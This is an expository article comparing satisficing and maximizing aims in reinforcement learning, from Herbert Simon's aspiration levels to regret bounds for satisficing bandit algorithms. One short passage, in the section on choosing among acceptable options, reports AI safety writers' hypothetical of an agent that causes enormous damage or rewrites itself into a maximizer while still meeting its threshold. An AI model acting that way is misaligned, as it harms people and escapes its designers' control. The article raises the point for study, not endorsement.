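# The boundary between satisficing and optimization in reinforcement learning

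## Good enough and best: the two aims and the learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that it receives after each action. Most of the theory assumes that the agent is a maximizer, which picks the option with the highest expected reward. A satisficing agent, or satisficer, accepts any option that clears a set level, the aspiration level S, without looking for the best one. The choice between these aims affects how much an agent must find out before it can settle on a way of acting, and perhaps also what it does when its designers got the reward wrong.

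The idea of satisficing is older than reinforcement learning. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, developed it in two papers from 1955 and 1956 to explain how people and other organisms choose.

### Simon's chooser

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935, where the school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The agencies' heads seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, yet they constantly fought over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. Under textbook economics, they should have shifted money until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They didn't do this "because, intellectually, they couldn't". Nobody had a formula for what a dollar spent on either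 would achieve. One man thought of a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, the other as a place where children played under adult guidance.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described what the textbook account of rational choice requires. The chooser must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know which outcome each action will lead to, or at least the probability of each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people make such computations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious mind might be better at them than the conscious mind. His program of replacing this chooser with one who has limited knowledge, time and computing power became known as bounded rationality.

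Simon's main simplification was to let the payoff take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house may regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything over it as satisfactory and anything under it as unsatisfactory. Simon took the name for this dividing line, the aspiration level, from psychology. The obvious objection is that a seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are above the level. Simon's lasting answer was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller may never get to choose between the two prices. He also answered that the extra money may matter so little to the seller that the two-valued payoff is a fair approximation, but that is hard to believe for a house when the $9,000 difference is more than half the acceptable price.

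Satisficing reduces computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of a chess middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. A player who looks for a line that ends in a clearly won position, and then checks only the opponent's replies to it, examines far fewer continuations, under 100 in each of the two positions Simon tried. Two positions are a small sample, but the reason for the reduction is clear, because the player has to recognize a won position but doesn't have to rank won positions against each other. Simon drew the same contrast in linear programming, a method for planning under constraints. Requiring the payoff to exceed some amount adds another constraint, and once a plan meets all the constraints, there is no need to check whether a better one exists.

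When options come up in sequence, the chooser takes the first one that meets the level and stops searching. Simon named this satisficing. In his 1956 paper, the chooser is an organism. Collins (2012), in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon's later description, in which an animal searches a maze for the means to meet several needs that have no common measure, and fairly simple rules of choice are enough to keep it alive. On this view, natural selection requires only that survivors be fitter than the competitors they beat.

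The aspiration level rises when a chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falls when he finds them with difficulty. Simon called this a vague principle, and it is, but it solves two problems with a fixed level. If dozens of options meet a fixed level, the rule hardly narrows down which one the chooser will take, and raising the level leaves fewer of them. If no option meets it, lowering the level eventually makes one satisfactory. The chooser can also respond to failure by keeping the level and considering more options. Simon thought that more persistent organisms rely more on this response.

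A moving level also blurs the line between satisficing and maximizing, as Simon knew. The appendix to the 1955 paper returns to the example of selling a house. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price and sells if an offer reaches it. If he knows the probabilities of all future offers, the best price for today equals what he can expect to get if he refuses today and acts as well as possible afterwards. He can compute it backwards from the last day. For example, suppose he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On day three he expects $15,000, so on day two he should refuse anything lower. At the start of day two he can therefore expect (20,000 + 15,000 + 15,000)/3, or about $16,667, which is the best acceptance price for day one. The seller appears to satisfice because he takes the first offer that reaches a set level, but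 he is a maximizer who computed that level to get the highest expected price.

Simon replied that the calculation needs almost complete information about future offers, which real sellers lack. A real seller starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts, "without ever making probability calculations". In his Nobel lecture, Simon conceded that, in the long run, choice with adapting aspiration levels might be equivalent to optimal choice with the costs of search included. It mattered to him that a satisficer could reach that result, or come close, without the calculations.

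### A bandit with three arms

Simon's seller has a great advantage over a reinforcement learner because he can read the price of each offer when it arrives. A learner usually has to try an action many times to get a decent estimate of its value, because the same action can produce a high reward on one occasion and a low reward on the next.

The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". At every step, an agent chooses from a fixed set of options, called arms, and receives a random reward. The average reward depends only on the arm, and the agent does not know these averages. In *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) suggest applying this to a radio that must choose a channel. If a message gets through 70% of the time on one channel, 65% on a second and 50% on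 a third, and the reward is 1 when it gets through and 0 when it does not, the three arms have average rewards of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5.

The agent's policy is its rule for which action to take, or with what probability to take each one. A policy for an unknown bandit has to balance exploring, which means pulling an arm to learn about it, with exploiting, which means pulling the arm that looks best on the evidence so far. Every exploratory pull of the 0.5 arm gives up some expected reward, but an agent that never explores may keep pulling that arm forever after a few lucky messages.

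The hardest part of this example is telling the two good arms apart. By a rough calculation, an agent needs about 700 pulls of each before the difference of 0.05 between their averages is twice the standard error of the measured difference, a common minimum for taking a gap seriously. A maximizer has to do this, but a satisficer with S = 0.6 doesn't, since both arms are good enough. It still has to find out that an arm clears 0.6, which also takes pulls, particularly for the 0.65 arm, because its margin is small. According to a final project report published by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), an agent that seeks the optimum can never be sure it has found it, so it must occasionally return to options that look worse, while an agent that seeks only a certain level need not. Theorems show that how much exploration this saves depends on where S lies.

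In a bandit problem, pulling an arm does not change the rewards the arms give later. In most tasks, actions do have later effects, and the standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an action brings a reward and also changes the agent's state. If the radio runs on a battery, sending at high power gets more messages through now but drains the battery, so fewer get through later. The state is then the battery's charge, and a policy specifies the power setting to use at each level of charge. The agent compares whole policies, rather than single actions, by the average reward per step that each earns in the long run. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) extends the satisficing aim to MDPs with a learner that accepts any policy whose average reward is above the level. The number of possible policies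 grows quickly with the number of states. Ten levels of charge and two power settings already give 2^10, or 1,024, policies without any randomizing.

### Two ways to count what learning costs

To compare learners, theorists add up what each loses on the way. The usual measure is regret, here standard regret. Write μ* for the average reward of the best arm and μ(t) for the average reward of the arm that the agent pulls at step t. After T steps,

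standard regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of (μ* − μ(t)).

The formula uses averages and not the rewards that actually came in, so it doesn't punish an agent for bad luck on a good arm. Since the learner's choices depend on chance, theorems bound the expected value of this sum. Satisficing regret replaces the best arm with the aspiration level and ignores any surplus:

satisficing regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of max(S − μ(t), 0).

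Ten pulls of the 0.65 arm add 10 × (0.7 − 0.65) = 0.5 to standard regret. With S = 0.6, they add nothing to satisficing regret, because 0.6 − 0.65 is negative and negative differences count as zero. The same calculations for all three arms, and for two higher values of S, are shown below.

| Ten pulls of the arm that pays | Standard regret | Satisficing regret, S = 0.6 | S = 0.68 | S = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
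| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

At S = 0.68 only the best arm is good enough, so a satisficer with that level has the same aim as a maximizer. At S = 0.75 no arm is good enough, so the agent loses at least 0.05 on every pull however well it chooses, and its satisficing regret grows forever. A level is reachable if at least one option meets it on average, and most of the favorable results about satisficing hold only for reachable levels.

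Rewards above S do not offset rewards below it. An agent that alternates between the 0.7 arm and the 0.5 arm averages 0.6, but with S = 0.6 it still incurs a satisficing regret of 0.1 on every second pull. Michel and colleagues print their definition with the average over the agent's own randomness taken inside the maximum. Read literally, that definition would assign no regret to an agent that tossed a fair coin between those two arms at each step. In their proof, however, each expected pull of an arm below S adds regret, as in the formula above, and that seems the better reading of "good enough".

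### Why the field aims at the maximum

Reinforcement learning adopted the goal of maximizing for mostly historical reasons, according to Ortner's research proposal, *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*. Richard Bellman introduced MDPs in the 1950s. Researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, then developed the theory for the case where the planner knows every state, reward and probability in the MDP. Computing the best policy is a natural goal in that case. In the 1980s AI researchers adopted the framework for agents that must learn the rewards and probabilities as they go. The existing theorems and algorithms were useful to them, and they kept the goal of maximizing without much argument. Arumugam, Kumar and Gummadi (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as still a default assumption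 of the field that an agent always explores in order to learn optimal behavior.

Operations research, as Simon remembered it, was never purely about finding the optimum. He had worked on how a factory should smooth its production when demand fluctuates. Solving the full problem required too much computation, so he and his colleagues assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best rule a simple linear one. That rule was optimal for the simplified factory and, with luck, satisfactory for the real one. Simon counted this as one way to satisfice. The other was to look for a satisfactory solution in a more realistic model, and he did not think either was better in general. By that standard, much of reinforcement learning has been satisficing all along, because its MDPs are also simplified models of the world.

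Ortner objects that most practical problems are about getting a job done, and that optimality is irrelevant to them. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner give the examples of going to work, washing the dishes and mowing the lawn. There are many good ways to do each, none stands out as best, and it is often hard even to define "best". The FWF project summary uses the example of a self-driving car that has to get its passenger to work on time. The car doesn't need to find the fastest or shortest route, and computing either to the second or the inch is practically infeasible. Most current algorithms still require someone to restate such tasks as optimization problems first.

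The objection is right about dishes but less convincing about chess. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner also mention chess as a case where playing better than most people is enough, but programmers did not stop when their engines beat the world champion. Restating a task is sometimes easy. For example, one can give the car a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. But a maximizer with that reward must still find out whether some other route arrives on time 99.2% of the time instead of 99.1%, which nobody asked it to do. Ortner hopes to save this extra work. He also suspects that the fixation on optimality is one reason theory has not been able to guarantee that learning algorithms are reliable, though this is only an opinion in a funding proposal.

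The two aims are hard to keep apart even in Ortner's own algorithms because, as he notes, their planning step still uses plain optimization. The learner computes the best policy for its current estimate of the MDP and then checks whether that policy clears the level. A satisficer can therefore compute an optimum while looking for a policy that is good enough, just as the house seller with perfect information maximizes by using a threshold. What separates the two aims? Where does one turn into the other as S rises from 0.6 past 0.65 and toward 0.7? How does the difference affect how much an agent must explore, and how much harm it can do when the reward is not quite what its designers wanted?

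## Four ways to build a threshold into an agent

To use an aspiration level, an agent's designer must decide what to compare with it. Four rules cover most of what people mean by satisficing. In the formulas, X is the uncertain outcome of an option, P is probability, and E is expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

- Probability rule: choose the option with the highest P(X ≥ S), the chance that the outcome reaches the level.
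- Capped rule: choose the option with the highest E[min(X, S)], so that any outcome above S counts as S.
- Average rule: accept any option with E[X] ≥ S.
- Search rule: examine the options in some order and take the first one whose value reaches S.

Suppose S = 9. Option A gives 9 for certain. B gives 20 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. C gives 10,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing. The table also includes option D, which gives 8.5 for certain.

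| Option | E[X] | P(X ≥ 9) | E[min(X, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 18 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| C | 10 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| D | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |

If the choice is between A, B and C, a maximizer takes B, while an agent with the probability rule or the capped rule takes A. Under the average rule all three are acceptable, even though C gives nothing 999 times in 1,000. An agent with the search rule takes whichever option it examines first, if it checks the average value.

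If D replaces A, an agent with the probability rule switches to B, because D never reaches 9. An agent with the capped rule takes D, because 8.5 is higher than 8.1. The capped rule accounts for how far an outcome falls short, and D misses by only half a point. Under the average rule, D fails, while B and C remain acceptable.

Bandit theorists define satisficing regret by the average rule, comparing S with an arm's average reward, so an arm like C adds no regret. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) defends thresholds on the average for cases where success depends on many decisions together. Its example is an animal that must eat a minimum amount each day and makes many small foraging choices, so that good and bad luck mostly cancel out. That is reasonable for ordinary food sources, but making many choices wouldn't help much with C. After 1,000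 tries, the chance of having received nothing is still 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

When each decision has to succeed by itself, Reverdy and colleagues set a threshold M on the single reward and a second threshold on the probability of reaching M. The spread of the rewards then matters as well as their average. If an arm's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of reaching M is Φ((m − M)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With M = 9, an arm with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 succeeds 84% of the time. A maximizer would prefer an arm with mean 12 and standard deviation 6, but that arm succeeds only 69% of the time.

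In the radio example, a threshold on single rewards saves the agent no work. Each reward is either 1 or 0, so the probability that it reaches 0.6 equals the channel's average, and the expected value of min(X, 0.6) is 0.6 times that average. Under either rule, the agent prefers the 0.7 channel to the 0.65 channel, just as a maximizer does, and needs as much work to tell them apart. Only the average rule and the search rule can let it avoid that work.

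### Maximizing a different utility

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and a maximizer in the economist's sense picks the option with the highest expected utility. The probability rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with u(x) = 1 when x ≥ S and 0 otherwise, because the expected value of that function is P(X ≥ S). The capped rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with u(x) = min(x, S).

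So these two agents are maximizers whose utility stops rising at S. They have no reason to give up A for B, but they also have no reason to stop looking for improvements while success is uncertain. If an agent with the probability rule has a plan that reaches S with probability 0.999 and finds another with 0.9999, it switches, and it switches again for 0.99999, however much trouble the new plan involves, unless that trouble is reflected in the outcome.

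The probability rule can also produce reckless choices. If only C and D are available, the agent gives up D's certain 8.5 for C's one-in-1,000 chance of reaching the level, because it treats 8.5 and 0 as equally bad failures. It avoids long shots only when a safer option can reach the level. An agent with the capped rule would choose D.

Simon also used a payoff with two values, but not always in this way. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes a procedure from Simon's 1955 paper in which the chooser first marks the satisfactory outcomes and then looks for an option that can lead only to those. The procedure doesn't require probabilities. In the example, A passes, while B and C fail because each might give nothing. If D replaces A, no option passes. Giarlotta and Petralia note that Simon's basic procedures may yield no solution or more than one.

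### Which acceptable option?

The average rule has the same gap. It sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable but doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Writers on AI safety have objected that the behavior of such a satisficer is therefore undefined. The rule doesn't limit the agent to the minimum needed to reach its level. Suppose the agent can reach its level by pressing a button one minute from now. Any plan that ends with the button pressed is acceptable, including one that does enormous damage during the minute or one in which the agent rewrites itself as a maximizer. A designer who wants the agent to have little effect on the world has to specify that separately.

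This objection seems right, but it applies to an unfinished design. Any program that runs will pick something, so it has a tie-breaking rule even if nobody planned one. That rule can matter more than S. If the agent takes the acceptable option with the highest average, it takes B, and S makes no difference as long as at least one option passes. If it takes the acceptable option with the lowest average, it takes A and comes close to aiming at an exact value. If it picks among A, B and C with equal probability, its average outcome is about 12.3, well above the level, but it gets less than 9 more than a third of the time.

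When the agent has to learn the averages, S can matter even if ties go to the highest one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes one such algorithm, policy satisficing. While no action has a measured average above S, the agent acts at random; otherwise, it takes the action with the highest measured average. A radio with S = 0.6 that has good early results on the 0.65 channel may stay there and never get a decent estimate for the 0.7 channel. It maximizes over its current estimates, and S only determines when it stops trying to improve them.

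A learner also needs a rule for how sure it must be that an arm meets the threshold. Reverdy and colleagues make this a separate setting, δ, and let the agent settle for an arm when it assigns a probability above 1 − δ to the arm's average reaching the threshold. With δ = 0 the agent requires certainty, which no finite number of pulls can provide, so it never stops exploring, however low the threshold is.

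When several options meet the threshold, the search rule takes the first one it encounters. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) separates Simon's idea into an aspiration level and a stopping rule, and the average rule lacks the second. The search rule also needs a fallback for when no option passes. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first good one, or the last candidate if none is good enough. In *Search and Satisficing*, Dean (2017) describes a car buyer who, after rejecting every car on the lot, goes back and buys the best of them.

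### What an observer can learn from choices

If a satisficer always searches in the same order, an observer cannot tell it from a maximizer by watching what it chooses.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove this with a short construction. Suppose the employer's candidates are a, b, c and d, with qualities −1, −2, 1 and 3, and her level is 0. If all four apply, she hires c and never meets d. If only a and b apply, she hires b, the last one. A ranking that matches her behavior has the satisfactory candidates in interview order, followed by the unsatisfactory ones in reverse order, which gives c, d, b, a. Whichever of the four apply, she hires the highest-ranked applicant.

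The result is not trivial, because most patterns of choice don't fit any ranking. With three options, there are 24 ways to assign a choice to every set of two or three, and only six of them fit a ranking. Any pattern that fits has property α, which means that removing options the chooser didn't pick never changes the choice. The employer's choices have this property because the first good candidate is still the first good one when others drop out.

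However, the ranking puts c above d only because c comes earlier in the alphabet, even though d is a much better candidate. Conversely, any maximizer with a strict ranking behaves like a satisficer who considers options from most to least preferred and finds all of them good enough. Choices from sets support both descriptions equally.

An observer who knows the order and sees it change can learn more. If d's interview comes before c's, a satisficer hires d, while a maximizer hires the same person in either order. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, show that a satisficer then chooses like someone who grades each option only as good or bad and takes the first good one, or the last option if none is good. Choices from all possible lists identify these grades uniquely, so the observer can work out who is good enough for the employer, but not that she considers d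 better than c.

Order effects can be large. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981 in which travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. American owned the booking system, which gave it a reason to list its own flights first, and smaller airlines accused it of doing so. The US government began to regulate the displays. The percentages alone do not prove that the agents were satisficing, because a sensible display also puts good flights first.

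Dean points out that satisficing fits any data if the order of the options can change and the observer doesn't see it, because one can assume that every option is good enough and that the person chose whichever came first. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* reaches a slightly more hopeful conclusion.

This 2024 paper considers a population whose members agree on what each option is worth but differ in their levels and search orders. The frequency of each choice then narrows down the possible distributions of levels, but not to a single one. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) finds that the equivalence fails when options come in an endless sequence and the chooser looks only at an initial stretch of it. In that setting, maximizing a preference is a special case of satisficing.

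Another approach is to record the search itself. In experiments that Dean describes, people chose among sums written in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and each option was worth the total of its sum. They missed the best option 7% of the time with ten short sums and 65% of the time with 40 long ones. In a second version, 76 people could change their selection whenever they liked, and the computer recorded their current selection at a random moment within two minutes. This gave them a reason to select the best sum they had found so far, so each change showed a step in the search.

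If people are satisficing, such data should show them switching only to better options, and a single level should separate the values at which they stop from those at which they continue. Someone who stops at 6 in one round and moves past 6 in another has no fixed level. Dean concludes that people broadly searched one option after another, and estimates their levels by allowing for some noise. With short sums, the estimated level rose from 9.54 for ten options to 15.54 for 40. That rise is inconsistent with a fixed level, but an adaptive level like Simon's might produce it.

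### Is satisficing only maximizing in disguise?

For the probability rule and the capped rule, the answer is yes. For the search rule with a fixed order, the answer is yes only in the sense that some ranking fits the choices. That ranking may not match what the chooser wants. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the extreme example of a person who, through some mental error, always picks what makes him least happy. A ranking fits his behavior perfectly, but it is the reverse of his real preferences.

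With the average rule and random tie-breaking, no strict ranking fits the agent's choices. One could still claim that the agent picks a best option by treating it as indifferent among all acceptable ones, but this makes the claim true of everyone and therefore uninformative about satisficers. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that if a choice only has to be one of the best, indifference among all options fits every possible pattern of choice.

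A more serious version of the claim has the agent maximize its payoff minus the cost of searching. The economist George Stigler modeled a used-car buyer this way in 1961, and the best policy can be a threshold, as it was for the house seller. Simon replied that such theories make the chooser's problem harder, because a person who couldn't work out the best choice must now also weigh the effort of calculating it more accurately against the benefit.

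Salant measures how much memory satisficing saves. He models the chooser as a simple machine that reads a list one option at a time, and counts the internal states it needs to keep track of what it has seen. A satisficer that takes the last option if none is good enough needs only one state, because it doesn't have to remember the options it has rejected. A maximizer choosing from n possible options needs n − 1 states, because it must remember the best option so far, but can stop as soon as the best possible one appears. Salant also proves that any rule with fewer states than maximizing must depend on the order of the list, so the order effects that distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer follow from its smaller memory.

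Satisficing saves less memory than it seems to. A maximizer choosing among 1,000 flights needs 999 states, but a computer can record which one it is in with ten bits. The saving also shrinks if the satisficer goes back to the best rejected option, as Dean's car buyer does, because it has to remember which option that was and needs one state for each unsatisfactory option. If S is so high that only the best option passes, it needs n − 1 states, the same as a maximizer.

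Salant's count leaves out the work of finding and examining options, which is usually much greater for a learning agent. The radio can remember which channel looks best with only a few bits, but it needs hundreds of messages to find out which one is best.

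## Bandits: when the loss from learning stops growing

An agent that wants the best channel has to keep testing the others. Suppose the radio tries the 0.5 channel 100 times, gets poor results and never uses it again. There is a small chance that a channel with such results is really the best one and had a bad run. If so, the radio loses something on every later message, so its expected loss grows in proportion to time. To prevent this, the radio has to keep lowering the chance of such a mistake by occasionally retrying channels that look worse. The chance shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, so a number of tries proportional to the logarithm of time is enough.

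An algorithm that does reasonably well on every bandit problem can't manage with less. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved this in 1985, and Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove it again in a few lines. When rewards are 0 or 1, the speed at which they reveal that an arm pays p rather than q depends on

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

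In the long run, the agent must pull an arm with average μ at least ln T / kl(μ, μ*) times in T steps. In the radio example, kl(0.5, 0.7) is about 0.087 and kl(0.65, 0.7) is about 0.0058. Each time the number of messages grows tenfold, the radio must therefore send at least 26 more on the 0.5 channel and about 400 more on the 0.65 channel, which adds about 25 to its standard regret.

A satisficer with S = 0.6 that has settled on the 0.65 channel is wrong only if that channel falls below 0.6. Every message it sends tests this, so it can stop exploring and still find out if it was wrong.

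Logarithmic growth may take a long time to begin, though. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each arm with the probability that it is best given the evidence so far. With six arms whose average rewards were between 0.005 and 0.05, its regret first grew almost in a straight line, because an agent that can't yet tell the arms apart pulls them all about equally often. They warn that many applications end before the logarithmic phase begins. A satisficer also has to go through an early phase, so the theorems below matter most for agents that run for a long time.

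### Simple-Sat

Simple-Sat, the simplest algorithm that Michel and colleagues propose, pulls each arm once and then follows the same rule as policy satisficing. If the highest measured average is at least S, it pulls the arm with that average. Otherwise, it picks an arm uniformly at random.

Suppose S = 0.6 and the radio has sent ten messages on each channel. Five got through on each of the 0.7 and 0.65 channels and, by luck, seven on the 0.5 channel. The radio now uses the 0.5 channel, the only one that looks good enough. If five of the next eleven messages get through, the channel's measured average drops to 12/21, or 0.57. No channel looks good enough any more, so the radio picks at random until one does.

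The proof that the loss stops growing is short and depends on how often the agent pulls a failing arm. A failing arm's shortfall, d, is the distance from its average up to S, and the smallest shortfall among the failing arms is the satisficing gap. The exceeding gap, e, is the distance from S up to the best arm's average.

The agent pulls the failing arm once at the start. After that, it may pull the arm because the arm's measured average is at least S. After n pulls, the chance of this is at most exp(−nd²/2), and these chances sum to at most 2/d² over all n. The agent may also pull the failing arm at random, which it does only when every measured average is below S. It is then equally likely to pick the best arm, so the expected number of random pulls is the same for both arms. After n pulls, the best arm's measured average is below S with a probability of at most exp(−ne²/2). These probabilities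 sum to at most 2/e² over all n, so the expected number of random pulls of each arm is also at most 2/e².

The expected number of pulls of a failing arm is therefore at most 1 + 2/d² + 2/e², and each of them costs d. Adding up over the failing arms gives

satisficing regret ≤ sum over failing arms of (d + 2/d + 2d/e²).

The bound does not depend on the number of steps T, so the agent's expected satisficing regret stays below the same number however long it runs. The agent may still have to try every arm, as Michel and colleagues point out, but its total exploration is limited.

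If an agent explores for a fixed number of steps and then commits to one arm, its expected loss can keep growing because it may have committed to the wrong arm. Suppose it pulls a 0.7 arm and a 0.5 arm 100 times each and then commits to whichever did better. By a normal approximation, it picks the wrong one about 0.16% of the time. With S = 0.6, this mistake loses 0.1 per step, so the expected loss grows by 0.00016 per step and reaches about 160 after a million steps. More exploration slows this growth, but no fixed amount stops it. Simple-Sat can also settle on the 0.5 arm, but it eventually leaves because the arm's average drops below 0.6. Research on thresholding bandits, in which an agent has a limited number of tests to sort all arms into those above and those below a threshold, doesn't solve this problem because it counts errors in the final answer, not losses along the way.

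### What the two gaps cost

With arms of 0.7 and 0.5, the Simple-Sat bound is about 40 at S = 0.6. It is lowest, at about 36, near S = 0.58. At S = 0.51 it is about 201, nearly all from 2/d, because the 0.5 arm falls short of S by only d = 0.01 and is hard to rule out. At S = 0.69 it is about 3,811, nearly all from 2d/e², because the 0.7 arm exceeds S by only e = 0.01.

These figures are pessimistic because they cover rewards as noisy as a normal distribution with variance 1. For rewards of 0 or 1, a sharper inequality divides the last two terms by four, which reduces 40 to about 10. But even a quarter of 3,811 is a lot for two arms that are 0.2 apart. An agent would have to pull the 0.5 arm about 19,000 times to lose 3,811, so the bound is useless for shorter runs.

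Simple-Sat itself is part of the cause. At S = 0.69, the measured average of the 0.7 arm often falls below S, and the agent then goes back to picking arms at random. At S = 0.7, the measured average is about as likely to be below S as above it, however many pulls the agent has made, so the random picks never end. A better algorithm might avoid this, or the problem itself might be hard when S is close to the best average.

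The answer comes from work on how much a maximizer gains from knowing the best average μ* in advance. In *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied an agent that knows μ* and the gap Δ between the best arm and the next one. With two arms, the agent can set a threshold halfway between their averages, and its standard regret then stays below Δ + 16/Δ forever. Simple-Sat adapts this idea, with S as the threshold. Bubeck and colleagues trace the idea to Lai and Robbins, who proved in 1984 that regret is bounded for an agent that knows a value separating the best arm from the rest. If the agent knows only Δ, regret can still grow with the logarithm of time.

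What about an agent that knows μ* but not Δ? Bubeck and colleagues published a theorem with a logarithmic lower bound for this case, but later withdrew the proof. Garivier and colleagues then gave an algorithm with constant regret. It treats an arm as a candidate as long as its measured average is above

μ* − √(4 ln n / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. The agent picks at random among the candidates, and if there are none it pulls every arm once. The allowance for bad luck makes the difference. At its nth pull, the best arm fails the test with a probability of at most 1/n², and these probabilities add up to less than 2. The agent can therefore expect to reject the best arm fewer than two times in all, even though the threshold has no room to spare.

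A satisficer can use the same algorithm with S in place of μ*, as Michel and colleagues suggest. Its regret is then at most the sum of 36 ln(17/d)/d + 3d over the failing arms, which does not depend on e. For arms with means 0.7 and 0.5, the two bounds compare as follows.

| S | d | e | Simple-Sat | Garivier and colleagues, with S for μ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 201 | 26,778 |
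| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 1,849 |
| 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3,811 | 852 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | none | 800 |

So the blow-up near S = 0.7 is specific to Simple-Sat and its bound, and the problem itself does not keep getting harder as S approaches the best average. However, the table compares guarantees, not performance. Near S = 0.5 the second algorithm has a very large bound, because it takes a very long time to rule out an arm whose average is just below S.

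### The lower bound that was wrong

For some years, published work implied that satisficing regret could not stop growing. Reverdy and colleagues adapted UCL ("upper credible limit"), a maximizing algorithm that gives each arm an optimistic estimate that shrinks as evidence comes in. Their satisficing version pulls any arm whose optimistic estimate is above S. They proved that its satisficing regret grows at most logarithmically, and they also published a lower bound according to which every algorithm's satisficing regret must grow at least logarithmically.

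Reverdy and colleagues took the lower bound from a problem in which the agent pulls m arms at every step and has to find the m best. They set m to the number of arms above S, but a satisficer can stop once it has found one of them. Michel and colleagues identified this error in 2023. The two groups define satisficing regret a little differently, since Reverdy and colleagues also consider how strongly the agent believes that an arm is good enough. The lower bound is still wrong, because the regret in the Simple-Sat theorem is at least as large as Reverdy and colleagues' regret, so if it stays below a constant, theirs does too.

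An official correction by Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2021), *Correction to “Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems”*, repairs the proof of the upper bound but does not fix the mistaken lower bound. The original proof had ignored that the number of times an agent pulls an arm depends on the rewards it has already received. In the corrected version, the bound for the algorithm above is still logarithmic. For two related algorithms, which may stop once they are sure enough, bounds that had been constant now grow with log log T. Reverdy and colleagues call this effectively constant in any realistic application, which seems reasonable, since ln ln T is 2.6 for a million steps and 3.3 for a trillion.

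### When no arm is good enough

Simple-Sat is a bad choice if S might be unattainable. With S = 0.75, the radio would eventually have no channel that looks good enough, and from then on it would almost always pick at random.

No algorithm can keep satisficing regret constant in this case. The shortfall of each pull, S − μ(t), equals (S − μ*) + (μ* − μ(t)), and adding up over T steps gives

satisficing regret = (S − μ*)T + standard regret.

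The agent cannot change the first part, so it can only reduce its standard regret, which is also a maximizer's aim. A satisficer whose level is above every arm therefore faces the same logarithmic lower bound as a maximizer.

The agent usually doesn't know in advance which case it is in. Michel and colleagues designed Sat-UCB to handle both. It relies on UCB1, a standard maximizing algorithm that always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. After n pulls of an arm, the estimate at step t is the measured average plus √(2 ln f(t) / n), with f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)². Sat-UCB works as follows:

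1. Pull each arm once.
2. If any arm has a measured average of at least S, pull one of those arms.
3. Otherwise, if any arm has an optimistic estimate of at least S, pick one of those arms uniformly at random.
4. Otherwise, pull the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, as UCB1 would.

Line 2 does not specify which arm to pull when several look good enough, and the theorems hold for any choice among them. In experiments, the best choice was the arm with the largest share of its confidence interval above S.

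Sat-UCB works without being given information about whether S is reachable. If S is below μ*, its satisficing regret is at most the sum of d + 2/d + 7d/e² over the failing arms, which is the Simple-Sat bound with a 7 in place of a 2. If S is at or above μ*, its standard regret grows in the long run no faster than ln T times the sum of 2/Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is an arm's distance from μ*. For the radio, this is 50 ln T.

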